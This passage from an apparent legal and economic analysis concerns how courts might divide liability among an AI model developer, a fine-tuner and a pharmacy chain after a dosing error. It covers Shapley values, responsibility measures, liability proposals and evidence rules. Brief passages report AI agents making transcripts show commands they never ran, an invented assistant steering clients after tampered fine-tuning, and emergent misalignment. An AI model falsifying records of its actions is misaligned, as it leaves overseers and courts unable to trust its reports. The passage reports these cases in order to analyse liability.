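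## Methods and proposals for dividing fault

Complete logs and repeated tests could show how often the pharmacy's system gets a dose wrong when each company is careful or careless. A court would still need a rule for deciding how much of the injured patient's €600,000 award each of the three companies should pay. Economists, computer scientists and lawyers have proposed several rules, which lead to very different shares.

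### Three careless companies and twelve errors

In this invented example, testers replay the pharmacy's orders with every combination of careful and careless contributions from the developer (D), the fine-tuner (F) and the pharmacy chain (P). For each combination, they count the wrong doses per 100 orders beyond those that occur when all three companies are careful.

| Careless companies | None | D | F | P | D, F | D, P | F, P | All three |
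|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added wrong doses | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 12 |

The simplest measure of a company's part in the harm is its but-for contribution, the number of errors that would disappear if that company alone had been careful. Let N be the group of all three companies, and v(S) the number of added errors when only the companies in group S are careless. The but-for contribution of company i is v(N) − v(N without i):

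- Developer: 12 − 9 = 3
- Fine-tuner: 12 − 4 = 8
- Pharmacy chain: 12 − 4 = 8

These add up to 19, more than the 12 errors to be divided, because the contributions interact as they did in the earlier two-company test. A court that charged each company for its but-for contribution would collect €950,000 for a €600,000 injury.

Causes of disease can interact in the same way. *Causality and Association* (2007) cites population studies in which asbestos multiplied the risk of lung cancer by about 6, smoking by 11, and the two together by 51. Compared with a baseline risk of 1, asbestos alone adds 5 and smoking alone adds 10, so the other 35 of the total increase of 50 come from the combination.

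A court could avoid double counting by adding the companies' carelessness one at a time, starting with the developer, then the fine-tuner, then the chain. The developer's carelessness adds 1 error, the fine-tuner's adds 3 (raising the total to 4) and the chain's adds 8 (raising it to 12). The shares add up to the correct total, but each company pays for every interaction between its own carelessness and that of the companies before it. Reversing the order attributes 1 error to the chain, 8 to the fine-tuner and 3 to the developer. That change alone cuts the chain's bill from €400,000 to €50,000.

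### The Shapley value

The Shapley value solves this problem by averaging over all possible orders. It comes from game theory, and its original purpose was to divide a profit that several producers had earned together, according to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021). Three companies can become careless in six different orders:

| Order | Added by D | Added by F | Added by P |
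|---|---|---|---|
| D, F, P | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| D, P, F | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| F, D, P | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| F, P, D | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| P, D, F | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| P, F, D | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Sum | 13 | 31 | 28 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 13/6 | 31/6 | 28/6 |
| Share of the 12 errors | 18% | 43% | 39% |

The general formula for company i is:

φᵢ = Σ [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

The sum runs over every group S that includes company i. Here s is the number of companies in that group, n is the total number of companies, and the exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which company i joins just after the rest of the group. For the developer, the formula gives (1/3 × 1) + (1/6 × 2) + (1/6 × 3) + (1/3 × 3) = 13/6.

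In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) apply the Shapley value to tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. They also propose that, under any acceptable division, each party should pay at least for the harm it would have caused alone and at most for the harm its participation added.

| Company | Minimum | Shapley share | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
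| Developer | €50,000 | €108,333 | €150,000 |
| Fine-tuner | €100,000 | €258,333 | €400,000 |
| Pharmacy chain | €50,000 | €233,333 | €400,000 |

These limits rule out some positions that "degree of control" would allow. Neither the chain nor the developer could demand that the other pay 70 percent, or €420,000, because that is almost three times the developer's maximum and €20,000 more than the chain's. Even equal thirds would overcharge the developer. However, the method was designed to divide a known loss, and average error rates can't show whether the developer had anything to do with this patient's order.

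The basic Shapley value measures only causation, so two companies that add the same harm pay the same even if one ignored a warning. Ferey and Dehez add weights for fault and show that this matches the Restatement's method of dividing the harm by cause as far as possible, then assigning percentages of responsibility for each indivisible part.

Their main example is *Webb v Barclays Bank*, an English case from 2001. An employee fell on the bank's forecourt, and a hospital later negligently advised her to have her leg amputated. The Court of Appeal left the bank to pay the £53,945 in damages for the fall. It assigned 25% of the £112,008 for the amputation to the bank and 75% to the hospital trust, because the doctors' negligence was much more responsible for the amputation. In total, the bank bore £81,947 and the trust £84,006.

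In the pharmacy case, the fine-tuner alone causes 2 errors, the chain alone causes 1, and the two together cause 9, so 6 come from the combination. The Shapley value splits those 6 equally. If the chain had ignored the fine-tuner's warning, a court might hold it twice as responsible as the fine-tuner and assign it 4 of the 6, which would move €50,000 from the fine-tuner's bill to the chain's.

A fair division may still give companies the wrong incentives. Ferey and Dehez acknowledge that the best incentives sometimes require wrongdoers to pay more than the total damage. A company will weigh its precautions against all the harm they would prevent only if it expects to pay its full but-for contribution, which again brings the total to €950,000. The patient would then receive too much unless someone else kept the excess.

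*Causation and the incentives of multiple injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) studies the but-for test, which can also weaken incentives to take care. Suppose either the fine-tuner's or the chain's carelessness would be enough to cause all 12 errors. If both are careless, each could escape liability by showing that the other's carelessness would have caused the errors anyway. Under the Shapley value, each is liable for 6 errors, and either can avoid that liability by taking care.

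The method also requires far more testing in longer supply chains, with 8 test conditions for three companies and 1,024 for ten. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) describes a shortcut for networks in which one party's failure spreads to others. The shortcut gives more weight to parties that appear on many of the possible paths, especially short ones, and these weights equal the Shapley values of a related problem.

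### Responsibility for a single order

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) measures responsibility for one event instead of an average. A party that is a cause of the event has responsibility 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the party's own conduct decided the outcome. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each winning voter's responsibility is 1.

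Suppose an order goes wrong if the chain and at least one of the other two companies are careless, but not otherwise, and that all three were careless. The chain could have prevented the error by itself, so its k is 0 and its responsibility is 1. Without the chain's help, the developer and the fine-tuner could have prevented it only if both had been careful, so each has a k of 1 and a responsibility of 1/2. These degrees add up to 2, so a court would have to scale them down to 50 percent for the chain and 25 percent for each of the others. The Shapley values for the same order would be 67 percent for the chain and 17 percent for each of the others.

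The result also depends on how detailed the causal model is. Chockler and Halpern imagine Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle, with Suzy's rock arriving first. Each has a responsibility of 1/2 if the causal model includes only the two throws, but Suzy's is 1 and Billy's is 0 if it also includes which rock hit the bottle. A log showing which instruction the pharmacy's AI model followed could shift responsibility between the companies in the same way.

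Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected given its beliefs before it acted. If the developer thought there was a 10 percent chance that somebody would let its model order medicines in this way, its degree of blame is 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05. If a careful developer would have put the chance at 60 percent, the degree of blame by that standard is 0.3. A court can use either set of beliefs, but in negligence cases it would normally use the careful developer's.

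*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments in which Chockler and Halpern's measure was better than a simple counterfactual test at predicting how people assign responsibility within groups. The measure may therefore be easier to explain to a jury, but the experiments don't show that it divides money fairly.

### Deciding what "careful" means

All these calculations depend on what the testers substitute for each company's careless conduct. Suppose the first table assumes that a careful chain would have written a better prompt. The court then decides that a careful chain would also have had a pharmacist check every order, which would have caught all the added errors. Carelessness by the developer or fine-tuner now causes errors only if the chain is careless too, so the entries for D, F and the two together fall to zero.

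If the other entries stay the same, the Shapley shares become 12.5 percent for the developer, 33.3 percent for the fine-tuner and 54.2 percent for the chain. The chain's bill rises from €233,333 to €325,000, even though nothing about the accident has changed.

The court might also decide that the developer of a general-purpose model has no duty to test it on doses. The developer would then have acted carefully and would pay nothing. Under the original assumption about the chain, one of the 12 errors would be nobody's fault, and the fine-tuner and the chain would share the other 11 equally.

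Experiments can estimate how many errors a pharmacist would catch, but they cannot determine whether the chain owed its patients that check. A judge or jury has to decide that by weighing professional standards, the cost of checking and what the chain had been told.

This judgement matters even more where the law sets a threshold for fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, includes a rule that a defendant with at least 51 percent of the fault may have to pay the whole award, while one with 50 percent or less pays only its own share. Under this rule, if the other two companies are bankrupt, requiring a pharmacist's check would raise the chain's payment to the patient from €233,333 to the full €600,000.

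### Six ways of assigning the loss

The proposals differ mainly in how much of this analysis they require.

| Proposal | Rule | Facts it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of control | Each company pays in proportion to its control over the risk | What each could change, and how much difference that would have made |
| Cheapest prevention | The company that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost pays | The cost and effect of each company's precautions |
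| Single operator | The business that served the injured person pays, even without fault, and can then claim from the others | Who ran the system and profited from it |
| Fine-tuner liability | The fine-tuner pays for risks that its training added and that it had the capacity to control | Training records, tests before and after, and what was foreseeable |
| Layered intent | Shares depend on how specific each company's intentions were, what it should have foreseen and what it caused | Design decisions at every stage, and what each company knew |
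| Pooled compensation | A fund that all the companies pay into compensates the patient | That a covered system caused the injury or probably did, and how much each company uses such systems |

Dividing the loss by **degree of control**, as Parliament's 2020 draft would have done, requires a measure of control, and the result depends on which one is chosen. The Shapley value would give shares of 18, 43 and 39 percent. Scaling down the but-for contributions to total 100 percent would give 16, 42 and 42 percent.

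Counting power alone can make the comparison meaningless, because each of the three companies could have prevented every error by refusing to take part, and so each would have complete control. The best reply is to count only powers that a careful company would have used, but that again requires a judgement about care. Teichmann combines control with what each company could foresee, how it benefits and what it is capable of doing.

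### Putting the loss on the cheapest preventer

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to put the loss on the **cheapest cost avoider**, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose a wrong dose costs €500 on average, because most do little harm, and precautions cost the following amounts per 100 orders:

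| Company | Cost of care | Errors prevented if it alone takes care | Cost per prevented error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | €900 | 3 | €300 |
| Fine-tuner | €800 | 8 | €100 |
| Pharmacy chain | €2,400 | 8 | €300 |

The fine-tuner can prevent errors most cheaply, so it pays the whole €600,000. But 4 errors remain even if the fine-tuner is careful. The developer could prevent 3 of them for €900, which is less than the €1,500 of harm those errors would cause. A rule that makes only the fine-tuner liable gives the developer no direct reason to prevent them.

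A supporter of the rule would reply that the fine-tuner can pay the developer to take care, since any price between €900 and €1,500 benefits both. Such a deal is plausible if the developer hosts the model and has a contract with the fine-tuner, but much less plausible if the fine-tuner has downloaded the weights and has never spoken to the developer.

The economist Steven Shavell argued that a company that can't pay for the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent it, so making a small fine-tuner liable for €600,000 may achieve little if its assets are worth €50,000. He also argued that the choice between negligence and strict liability (liability without fault) affects how much a company does, as well as how carefully it does it. A careful chain pays nothing under negligence law, however many orders it automates, whereas strict liability makes it pay for every injury and so gives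 it a reason to automate fewer risky orders.

### A single responsible operator

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, proposes strict liability for high-risk AI systems. One operator, the business that controls the system and benefits from it, would pay the injured person in full. Its main defence would be force majeure, an extraordinary outside event. If the pharmacy chain's system counts as high-risk, the chain pays €600,000 and can then claim from the fine-tuner and the developer. Bertolini would also accept holding both the provider and the deployer liable, as the AI Act defines them.

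Bertolini doubts that joint and several liability is enough, because it requires every defendant to be responsible for at least part of the harm. In Bertolini's example, a driver with an AI-controlled prosthetic arm crashes. The cause might be the driver's mistake, a misread nerve signal or poor maintenance. If the maintenance had nothing to do with the crash, the maintenance company isn't liable. Holding it liable just because it controlled some risk would make every company in the chain insure against the whole loss.

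The weakness of holding a single operator liable is that the companies still have to divide the loss afterwards. If a contract limits the chain's claim against the developer to the annual fees of €20,000, the chain may bear nearly all of the loss. Bertolini replies that an operator can insure itself, pass the cost on through its prices and combine many claims about the same defect into one lawsuit. This is a good reason to let the patient sue the chain, but it is less convincing as a way of dividing the loss, especially when the operator is a single pharmacy with little bargaining power.

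Bertolini also argues that liability does little to prevent accidents, and would leave prevention mainly to safety regulation and companies' concern for their reputation. If that is right, it matters less which company finally pays, but safety regulation has to apply to the right companies.

### When a rule for one company changes another's behaviour

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model what happens when regulation covers only one company. A developer first brings a technology to safety level β₀. A specialist, such as a fine-tuner, then raises it to β₁, and the two share revenue that grows with β₁. Their payoffs are:

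- Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here δ is the developer's share of the revenue, r is the revenue per unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety for each company. Because the investments are squared, each further improvement costs more than the last. A regulator can set a minimum safety level, or floor, for either company. If c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, the model gives these results:

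| Regulation | Safety added by developer | Safety added by specialist | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Floor of 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 to the product's safety whatever the developer does, so the developer's investment makes the final product safer and earns the developer more revenue. With a safety floor of 0.49, the specialist has to make up whatever the developer leaves out, so the developer stops investing and the product ends up slightly less safe than it would be without regulation.

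Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this model, some floor below the unregulated safety level always has this effect if both companies receive part of the revenue. A floor for the specialist at or above the unregulated level can't backfire. Suitable floors for both companies can make the product safer and leave both better off. The companies can't reliably achieve this with a promise, because the specialist moves last and, once the developer had invested 0.5, would earn more by adding 0.25 than the agreed 0.5.

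The loss of safety in this example is only 0.01, though it can be larger when the developer keeps more of the revenue. The model doesn't include injured patients, lawsuits or recourse. In Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer says the model doesn't measure any existing law or show whether liability, audits or taxes would work best. Laufer concludes that looking for the one company best placed to prevent harm is a mistake, because the others will adjust their own efforts.

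This is a problem for the cheapest-preventer rule when the companies can't bargain. It is a smaller problem for Bertolini's proposal if recourse works, because the developer still expects to pay for its part. If contracts block recourse, the developer is in much the same position as in the second row of the table.

### Liability for fine-tuners

Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning as an ordinary use of a model, because fine-tuning changes what the model can do and what risks it poses. Zhang proposes basing fine-tuners' liability on their capacity to control those changes. The proposal includes a duty of care throughout the fine-tuning process, separate liability for data, an objective test of whether new capabilities were foreseeable, and duties to disclose risks and keep records.

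None of these elements gives a formula for calculating shares. In the pharmacy case, a reasonable share for the fine-tuner would be between €100,000, for the 2 errors it causes alone, and €400,000, for the 8 errors that its care would have prevented. The share would probably be lower if the developer hosted and screened the training, because the fine-tuner would then have had less control.

A fine-tuner's power to change a model can far exceed its ability to predict the result, as the experiments on emergent misalignment showed. Zhang's objective test partly addresses this problem by holding the fine-tuner responsible for what a competent company would have foreseen, and the fine-tuner can test the finished model before supplying it. A competent company would test a pharmacy model for dosing errors, but a strange reaction to a harmless formatting instruction is much harder to anticipate.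 The proposal also doesn't set the developer's or the pharmacy chain's share of the fault.

### Layers of intent

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, bases liability on the human intentions built into an AI system and divides them into five layers: the goal that training optimises, the training itself, deployment, the user's instructions, and care after deployment. At each layer, a court would ask whether the conduct was attributable to the company, whether it foreseeably caused the harm, and what share of the responsibility the company should bear for it. Hilbert has given expert evidence in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI.

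A more specific intention brings more responsibility. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The developer chose the probabilities, though not the side that came up, and it is responsible for risks it knew or should have known about.

The **layered intent** framework doesn't prescribe numbers. Suppose a court grades the specificity of intent at 1 for the developer's general model, 2 for the fine-tuner's training on pharmacists' conversations and 3 for the chain's decision to automate orders. Multiplying these grades by the but-for contributions gives 3, 16 and 24, or shares of 7, 37 and 56 percent. If the court found that nobody could separate the contributions, Hilbert would apply joint and several liability.

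The framework relies heavily on those grades, which favour whoever makes the most general product. A developer that supplies the same faulty model to every industry has a less specific intention than a pharmacy chain, but it may have far more power to prevent harm. Hilbert replies that foreseeability counts too, so a developer that knew its model misread decimal points can't rely on having had no particular pharmacy in mind. This makes the framework more reasonable but also closer to ordinary comparative fault, and the court must still set the shares.

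### Pooled compensation

When nobody can establish each party's share of fault, Hilbert suggests several existing schemes as templates. In the United States, an excise tax on each dose of vaccine pays for a compensation fund, and nuclear operators contribute to a common insurance pool. About 60 percent of the vaccine fund's awards come from settlements in which the government does not conclude that the vaccine caused the injury.

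**Pooled compensation** would pay the pharmacy's patient without a trial over the fine-tuning. A levy of five cents per automated order would raise the €600,000 from 12 million orders. The companies' contributions would depend on the levy's design, not on which of them had been careless in this case.

A flat levy gives careful companies no advantage over careless ones. A fund could charge more to companies with worse records, or recover money from those it could prove were at fault. But both measures require some of the causal evidence that the fund was supposed to make unnecessary. Hilbert therefore presents such funds as an addition to fault-based liability. They would be most useful when the logs are missing or the responsible company is bankrupt.

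### Giving up control to avoid liability

Any rule that ties liability to control gives companies a reason to reduce their control. With the first table's numbers, a developer that hosts the model would owe €108,333. If courts counted only the control each company had on the day of the order, the developer could reduce its bill to zero by publishing the weights beforehand. The dosing error would still be in the file, and if the loss of central monitoring raised the number of errors from 12 to 14, the developer would have saved money by making the system more dangerous.

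Several proposals could lead to this result. Teichmann defends relaxing some of a developer's duties after release, and Hilbert would reduce a developer's liability when a later company removes the model's safeguards. Both positions are sensible for events the developer could neither foresee nor influence, but they shouldn't cover the decision to release the model.

A court can avoid rewarding companies for giving up control by assessing each decision as of the time the company made it, including the decision to publish the weights. It should compare the developer's choice with what a careful developer would have done with the same model and test results. If a careful developer would have fixed the dosing error first, or offered the model only as a hosted service, the actual developer is liable for the harm that would have prevented. If a careful developer would have released the same file,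 the actual developer isn't liable merely because it can't recall the copies.

Similarly, under American law, a company that owned a site when somebody dumped waste there can owe clean-up costs long after selling it.

Holding developers liable for everything that others later do with their weights would go too far, because it would discourage releases that are useful on balance. These include models that people can run themselves when hosted ones refuse to help. Hugging Face ran such a model after the July attack.

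Companies can also give up control on paper by moving a risky product to a subsidiary or small partner with few assets. Compulsory insurance, which Parliament's 2020 draft required for high-risk systems, would reduce the benefit of doing so.

### Monitoring that increases exposure

A simple calculation shows how strong the incentive not to monitor can be. Suppose the developer can monitor the pharmacy's orders for €1,000 per 100 orders and would stop 8 of the 12 errors. At €500 per error, this prevents €4,000 of harm, so it is clearly worthwhile. Whether the developer does it depends on which errors a court would hold it liable for:

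| Developer's cost per 100 orders | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Liable only for errors it saw | €0 | €3,000 |
| Liable for errors that a careful company would have stopped | €4,000 | €1,000 |

Under the first rule, a developer that monitors pays €1,000 for the monitoring and €2,000 for the 4 errors it saw too late, while a developer that doesn't monitor pays nothing. Under the second rule, a developer that doesn't monitor pays for the 8 errors it should have stopped, and one that monitors pays only for the monitoring, provided it responded properly to what it saw.

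Duties that begin only when a company receives notice of a problem create the same incentive as the first rule. Hilbert compares a deployer's duties to those of parents who learn that their child is bullying others online. Such a duty works for companies that receive complaints, but it rewards a company for making complaints difficult or deleting its logs early. Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame avoids this problem if the court bases it on what the company should have believed.

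Rules of evidence can also help divide fault. Zhang would require fine-tuners to keep records. Hilbert would presume that a system was defective if it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company showed that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A company that kept no logs would struggle to prove this.

Courts would still have to decide how much monitoring a careful company does. If the developer read every order, it would see the medical data of patients who never agreed to deal with the developer. If the chain chose zero data retention to protect those patients, a court could reasonably expect the chain to do the monitoring itself.

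## How far technical traces meet the legal tests

A patient who sues over a wrong dose must prove legal facts with records that engineers kept for other purposes. The table shows how far each of seven kinds of evidence can establish five things a court may want to know about a company: whether it influenced the system, could have prevented the harm, knew of the danger, consented to a modification, and caused the injury. "Partly" means the evidence needs support from something else.

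| Evidence | Past influence | Power to prevent | Knowledge | Consent to a modification | Causation | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possession of weights | No | Yes, for that copy | No | No | No | Whether the holder ran that copy |
| Provenance result | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Whether the model inherited the error |
| System prompt history | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Whether the model received exactly that text |
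| Tool permissions | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Whether narrower permissions would have stopped this order |
| Monitoring records | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | What the company chose not to watch |
| Update rights | No | Yes | No | No | No | Whether a working correction existed |
| Contracts | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Whether a party could technically do what the contract allowed |

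None of the seven traces proves causation by itself. A version history might show that the pharmacy chain deleted an instruction to check decimal points the day before the injury, but an expert would still have to rerun the order many times with the instruction restored.

### Powers that nobody used

Tracing reconstructs what happened, but legal tests of control often depend on what a company could have done. The log of the wrong order contains the prescription, the model's answer and the call to the ordering tool. It would be the same whether the developer could have suspended the fine-tuned model that morning but didn't, or had no power to suspend it.

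*FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the evidence that AI systems leave behind, similarly distinguishes the tools available to a system, which indicate what it might have been able to do, from the traces of their use, which show what it did. Evidence that a company had a power it did not use is more likely to appear in its administrator permissions, emergency procedures and records of past customer suspensions. An investigator can also ask the developer to shut off a test account while an expert watches.

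Staeves and colleagues checked their catalogue against the US investigation of a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber test car, which examined the responsibility of both Uber and the safety driver. Many of the 30 AI-related items in the public file were ordinary company documents, such as rules on phone use, driving hours and when the driver could switch on the automated system. The researchers recommend starting with such documents and often examining the model only as a last resort. One case study can't show that the catalogue is complete, but the advice fits the pharmacy well. A memo rejecting a pharmacist's check as too expensive would show more about the chain's control than any analysis of the weights.

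The model's behaviour is also poor evidence of intention. According to Staeves and colleagues, investigators can rarely tell from behaviour alone whether a developer introduced a property deliberately or it emerged by accident. A court that wanted to grade each company's intentions, as Hilbert proposes, would need design documents and emails.

### How much a positive match proves

Suppose the fine-tuner won't name its base model, and ten models are equally likely to be the source. The patient's expert runs a provenance test on the developer's model. The test detects 95 percent of true sources (its sensitivity) and wrongly matches 5 percent of other models (its false positive rate).

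In 1,000 such cases, the developer's model would be the true source in 100. The test would match it correctly in 95 of those and wrongly in 45 of the other 900. So 95 of the 140 matches, or about 68 percent, would be correct.

That would be enough under the usual American civil standard, which requires a fact to be more likely than not. It might fail in parts of Europe, where national law often requires a high degree of probability, as the European Union acknowledges in the recitals to its Product Liability Directive.

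If the expert tested all ten models and only the developer's matched, the probability would rise to about 98 percent, assuming the test's errors on different models were independent. They may not be, because the test can make similar mistakes on models trained on similar medical text. Ordinary evidence can help almost as much. If an invoice had raised the starting probability from 10 to 50 percent, the single match would have raised it to 95 percent.

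Even if a court knew for certain which model produced the order, it would not know who controlled the risk. The developer's model may have read doses correctly until the fine-tuner retrained it, and the chain could have stopped the order whichever model produced it. The probabilities also have to be multiplied. If the match is 68 percent likely to be right, and a correct match means a 60 percent chance that the error came from the original weights, the chance that both are true is 41 percent. A court that considered the two questions separately could find both proved, even though they are probably not both true.

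### Disclosure and presumptions in the European Union

The European Union lets patients win product liability cases with less evidence than this. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. This includes documents the defendant must compile from existing information, such as a list of every model version that served the pharmacy. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, so it would probably refuse a request for all the training data but might grant one for a single version's dosing tests.

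A court presumes that the product was defective if any of these conditions is met:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The recitals include a product that lacks legally required means of logging its operation.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.

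Once the claimant has established a defect, the court also presumes causation if the harm is typical of that defect. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but still faces excessive difficulties in proving them after disclosure, for instance because the case is technically complex. A claimant in an AI case doesn't have to explain how the system works or why its workings make proof difficult. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

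An order for ten times the prescribed dose might count as an obvious malfunction. The patient could then win against the manufacturer of the ordering system without any provenance test. But the system's malfunction doesn't by itself show that the developer's model was the faulty part.

All these presumptions concern defect or causation, not control. A manufacturer can't defend itself by showing that a defect arose after release if the cause was software within its control, but the directive doesn't specify who must prove that control. The companies will still need the evidence in the first table to argue about that, and about each other's shares.

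The directive also has substitutes for tracing. If the patient can't identify a manufacturer or another primarily liable company in the EU, they can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within a month of the request becomes liable itself. The recitals allow a court to treat a product as defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Matching file hashes could show that two pharmacies ran identical weights, though different system prompts might make their ordering systems different products.

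### Logs that are missing

The presumption about missing logging will have limited effect at first, because the AI Act's logging duties are among the high-risk duties that the EU has postponed, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The pharmacy's patient may therefore have to find a logging duty in some other law.

A developer that records everything but deletes the logs after 30 days has still equipped its product to keep logs, and it can't disclose what it no longer has. But the directive gives the patient three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the liable company. If the logs are gone by then, the patient may have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulties.

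American federal courts can also order disclosure, but a judge may tell the jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to keep them from the other side. Routine deletion before anyone expects a lawsuit normally carries no such penalty. A patient's lawyer should therefore immediately ask every known company in the chain, in writing, to preserve its records.

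### Evidence in the defendant's hands

The company with the best evidence is often the one with the most to lose. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates this with an invented financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can examine the weights and training data, and with high confidence links the behaviour to tampered fine-tuning examples. The firm that deployed the assistant can check its prompts, documents and tool logs, and reaches a medium-confidence conclusion. A regulator that sees only the outputs reaches a low-confidence conclusion, and then learns that the provider has already updated the model.

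Those grades reflect access, but a court also has to consider motive. A provider with complete access could truthfully report every test it ran without mentioning the tests it chose not to run. It could also disclose a log that is wrong, as when agents in the OpenAI incident made transcripts show commands they hadn't run. The best check is records from outside the defendant's systems, which in the pharmacy case are the doctor's prescription and the wholesaler's record of the order. Refusals and redactions can also become part of the dispute, as in California's case against OpenAI.

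The directive's disclosure rules cover only the parties to the lawsuit, including the patient if a defendant shows that it needs the patient's evidence. National law governs evidence held by third parties, so a company outside the lawsuit may not have to disclose what it holds. This gives the patient a reason to sue the developer, the fine-tuner and the chain together, even if one of them looks blameless. If the chain pays the €600,000 and then tries to recover money from the developer, national law governs that claim too, and the directive's disclosure right and presumptions may not help the chain.

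Trade secrets don't exempt a company from disclosure, but the court can restrict who sees a document or attends a hearing, or allow access only to a redacted version. Redacting model weights makes little sense because the most reliable provenance tests need the actual numbers. A neutral expert could instead compare the weights on the developer's premises and report only the result. Redacting a test report is riskier because the redacted pages may show that the developer knew about the dosing error.

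Privacy is harder to protect in the same way. To estimate how often the system gets doses wrong, an expert needs many other patients' prescriptions, and those patients aren't parties to the case. The expert could remove names before the analysis and publish only error rates. But a faithful rerun requires the exact text the model received, and removing an age or a diagnosis could change the dose it recommends. The court may therefore have to give a few people access to the full records under a duty of secrecy.

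### Expert evidence in American courts

A judge can keep a relevant technical result from the jury. Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering expert testimony must show that the testimony more likely than not helps the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges have also considered a method's known error rate.

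A provenance test with a measured false positive rate has an advantage here over an influence estimate without one. But an error rate measured on 4-billion-parameter models doesn't establish that an expert has reliably applied the test to a model a hundred times larger. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise treating training-data attribution and similar techniques as indicators, not automatic proof of causation. Staeves and colleagues similarly argue that methods for explaining a model's output are hard to defend in court because their uncertainty is unmeasured.

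Rule 702 may not apply if nobody testifies as an expert. For example, an employee of the pharmacy chain might feed the pharmacy's logs to an AI tool and print its finding that the developer's agent failed. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, describes a proposed Rule 707 that would hold such output to Rule 702's standards. The May 2026 redraft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, and would accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances. Some commenters wanted to require an expert every time, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough. The case for requiring an expert is strong for tools that analyse agents' failures, because even the better ones usually identify the wrong step as the source of the failure.

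The committee postponed the proposal for further study. The body above it did the same in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving it. For now, judges have to assess the employee's printout under the existing rules.

### The case for and against presumptions

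The main argument for presumptions is that the companies have the evidence and the patient doesn't. Hilbert points out that someone claiming negligence must identify what the defendant should have done differently inside a model with billions of parameters, which takes expertise, money and ideally access to a proprietary system. A company can produce its own test results far more easily. A presumption also gives the company a reason to keep those results, which counteracts the incentive to know as little as possible.

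The argument against them is that some companies will pay for harm they didn't cause. Opacity affects defendants too, especially small ones. A fine-tuner that downloaded its base model may need the developer's training records to show that its work was sound, but has no more access to them than the patient does. The recitals also list machine learning as one reason a case may be too complex to prove, so a rule meant for exceptionally difficult cases could become the normal rule for AI.

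An invented example shows when each argument is stronger. Patients bring 100 claims with poor evidence. If they must prove everything, 25 percent of the genuine claims succeed and all the unfounded ones fail. With a presumption in their favor, 90 percent of the genuine claims succeed, but companies defeat only half of the unfounded ones.

| Genuine claims per 100 | Wrong results with full proof | Wrong results with a presumption |
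|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45 | 26 |
| 20 | 15 | 42 |

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the presumption gives fewer wrong results once about 44 of the 100 claims are genuine. The directive's requirement that the claimant first show a likely defect or causal link is therefore essential. In this example, the presumption does better if courts take "likely" to mean more than even odds, but it could do worse if they accept a plausible story.

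Presumptions are harder to justify when the companies divide the loss among themselves, because each has some of the records, but they are still reasonable where one company has nearly all of them. Hilbert cites American environmental law, under which companies that contributed to pollution bear the burden of showing that they aren't liable for their share of the clean-up costs. A similar rule for recourse would let a single pharmacy claim from a large developer without first obtaining its training records. The rule should apply only after the pharmacy has shown that the developer's model was probably involved, and it should treat a developer's inability to monitor downloaded copies as a legitimate reason for not having logs from them.
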